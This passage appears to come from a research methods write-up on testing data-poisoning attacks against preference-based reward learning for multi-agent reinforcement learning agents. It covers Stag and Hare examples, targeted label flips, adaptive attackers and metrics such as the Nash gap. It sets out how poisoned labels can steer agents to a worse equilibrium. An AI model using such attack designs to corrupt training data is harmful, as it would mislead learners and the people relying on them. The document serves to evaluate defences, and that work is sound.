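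The earlier attack, which raises every agent's learned reward for Hare from 1.9 to 2.1, would give a different pattern. Agents that start at random would all switch to Hare and lose 2.1 each, whether there are two or 40. In the control, they would all keep choosing Stag and lose nothing. The loss per agent would jump when the second agent joins and then stay constant, so a test that started with two agents would miss the jump.

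The model used by Dai and colleagues makes it easy to build a control for tasks with several steps. Each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, but its next state also depends on its neighbours' states. Replacing the neighbours' states with a fixed value makes the agents independent without changing their reward functions. Dai and colleagues train all agents to maximise the group's average reward, so testers would have to give the agents separate goals to measure a meaningful Nash gap.

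### Which attacks and defences to compare

Random flips are too easy a test on their own. In the example with 40 agents, 100 random flips of an agent's labels would change only two or three of the labels about that agent's own deviation, and the estimated advantage of Stag would fall from 2.1 to about 2.02. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* tested a single simulated walker with much more random noise and found that its performance dropped noticeably only at a noise ratio of 0.2.

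The tester should compare random flips with the same number of flips concentrated on rare deviations. The difference in damage shows how much the attacker's choice of samples matters. Epsilon-corruption also lets the attacker replace trajectories, so a third attack should do this. The attacker should know which defence the learner uses, since a defence may look strong only because the attacks were designed for a different one. Repeating the test at several levels of epsilon, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 percent, would show whether damage rises gradually or jumps at a threshold.

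Comparing "separate" with "joint" defences also needs some care, because Nika and colleagues' joint method already fits each agent's rewards separately. The tester should change one step at a time:

| | Each agent computes its own policy | The learner searches for a joint policy with a small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trim each agent's labels separately | The single-agent method, run once per agent | Close to Nika and colleagues' method |
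| Judge each sample by all agents' labels together | Tests whether shared evidence helps | Joint at both steps |

In the left column, each agent would use the method of Mandal and colleagues and treat the others as part of its environment. The test should also include an undefended learner. In a one-step game, eight agents with two actions each have only 256 deterministic joint policies, so a computer can check them all. The same search is infeasible in larger games.

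Tests of a defence that judges all the labels together should include an attacker who flips every agent's label on the same samples and one who flips a single label per sample. Testing only one of these attacks could make the defence look much better or worse than it is.

Each condition needs many runs with newly generated labels, because the agents may switch equilibrium in some runs and not in others. If an attack causes a switch in 10 percent of runs, a test with five runs will miss it 59 percent of the time. With 20 runs, the chance of missing it is still 12 percent. The average loss can also be misleading. An average of 0.21 per agent could mean that every run lost 0.21, or that one run in ten lost 2.1 and the rest lost nothing.

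### What to measure

Dividing the Nash gap by the number of agents makes groups of different sizes comparable, but it can hide serious damage to one agent. In the example with 40 agents, the misled agent could gain 2.1 by switching back, yet the gap per agent is only 0.05. The tester should therefore also report the largest gain available to any single agent.

Total true reward shows when agents have switched to a worse equilibrium, which the Nash gap misses. The main comparison should be with the same learner trained on clean data, but the absolute reward matters too. In the earlier Stag and Hare example, the most cautious agents earned 1.68 each with or without poison, so their defence would look perfect if we measured only how much the attack reduced their reward.

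The distance from the clean-data policy shows whether behaviour changed, even if the total reward didn't. One simple version averages, over agents and situations, how much probability moved from one action to another. This distance should be compared with the distance between runs on clean data, since those can also end at different equilibria. In the example with 40 agents, the average is only 0.025, although the misled agent has changed its behaviour completely.

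A tester can tell whether the attacker controlled the outcome or merely disrupted training by counting how often the agents reach the attacker's target. The tester should also count this for agents trained on clean data, in case they often reach the target anyway.

| Nash gap per agent | Total true reward | Distance from clean-data policy | Attacker's target reached | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
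| Small | Almost unchanged | Small | Rarely | The defence held against this attack |
| Small | Large loss | Large | Often | The group moved to a worse equilibrium, as from Stag to Hare |
| Small | Almost unchanged | Large | Often | The group moved to an equilibrium with a similar total, perhaps at some agents' expense |
| Small | Almost unchanged | Small | Often | The attack misled one agent in a large group, or the target was close to normal behaviour |
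| Large | Large loss | Large | Rarely | The attack disrupted coordination without controlling the result |
| Large | Large loss | Small | Either | A small change affected a crucial decision |
| Large | Almost unchanged or higher | Large | Either | The group does well, but some agents would gain by deviating |
| Either | Low with and without poison | Small | Rarely | The defence is too cautious to be useful |

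The tester should compare each row with the control. If the control shows the same loss, the cause is too little data or a poor reward estimate. If the loss is much larger when the agents interact, their interaction has amplified the damage.

In larger environments, nobody can calculate the best deviation exactly. The tester can instead retrain one agent on its true reward while the others keep their policies, and repeat this for each agent. The gain from retraining is a lower limit on what the agent could gain, so a small gain may just mean that the retraining didn't find the best deviation.
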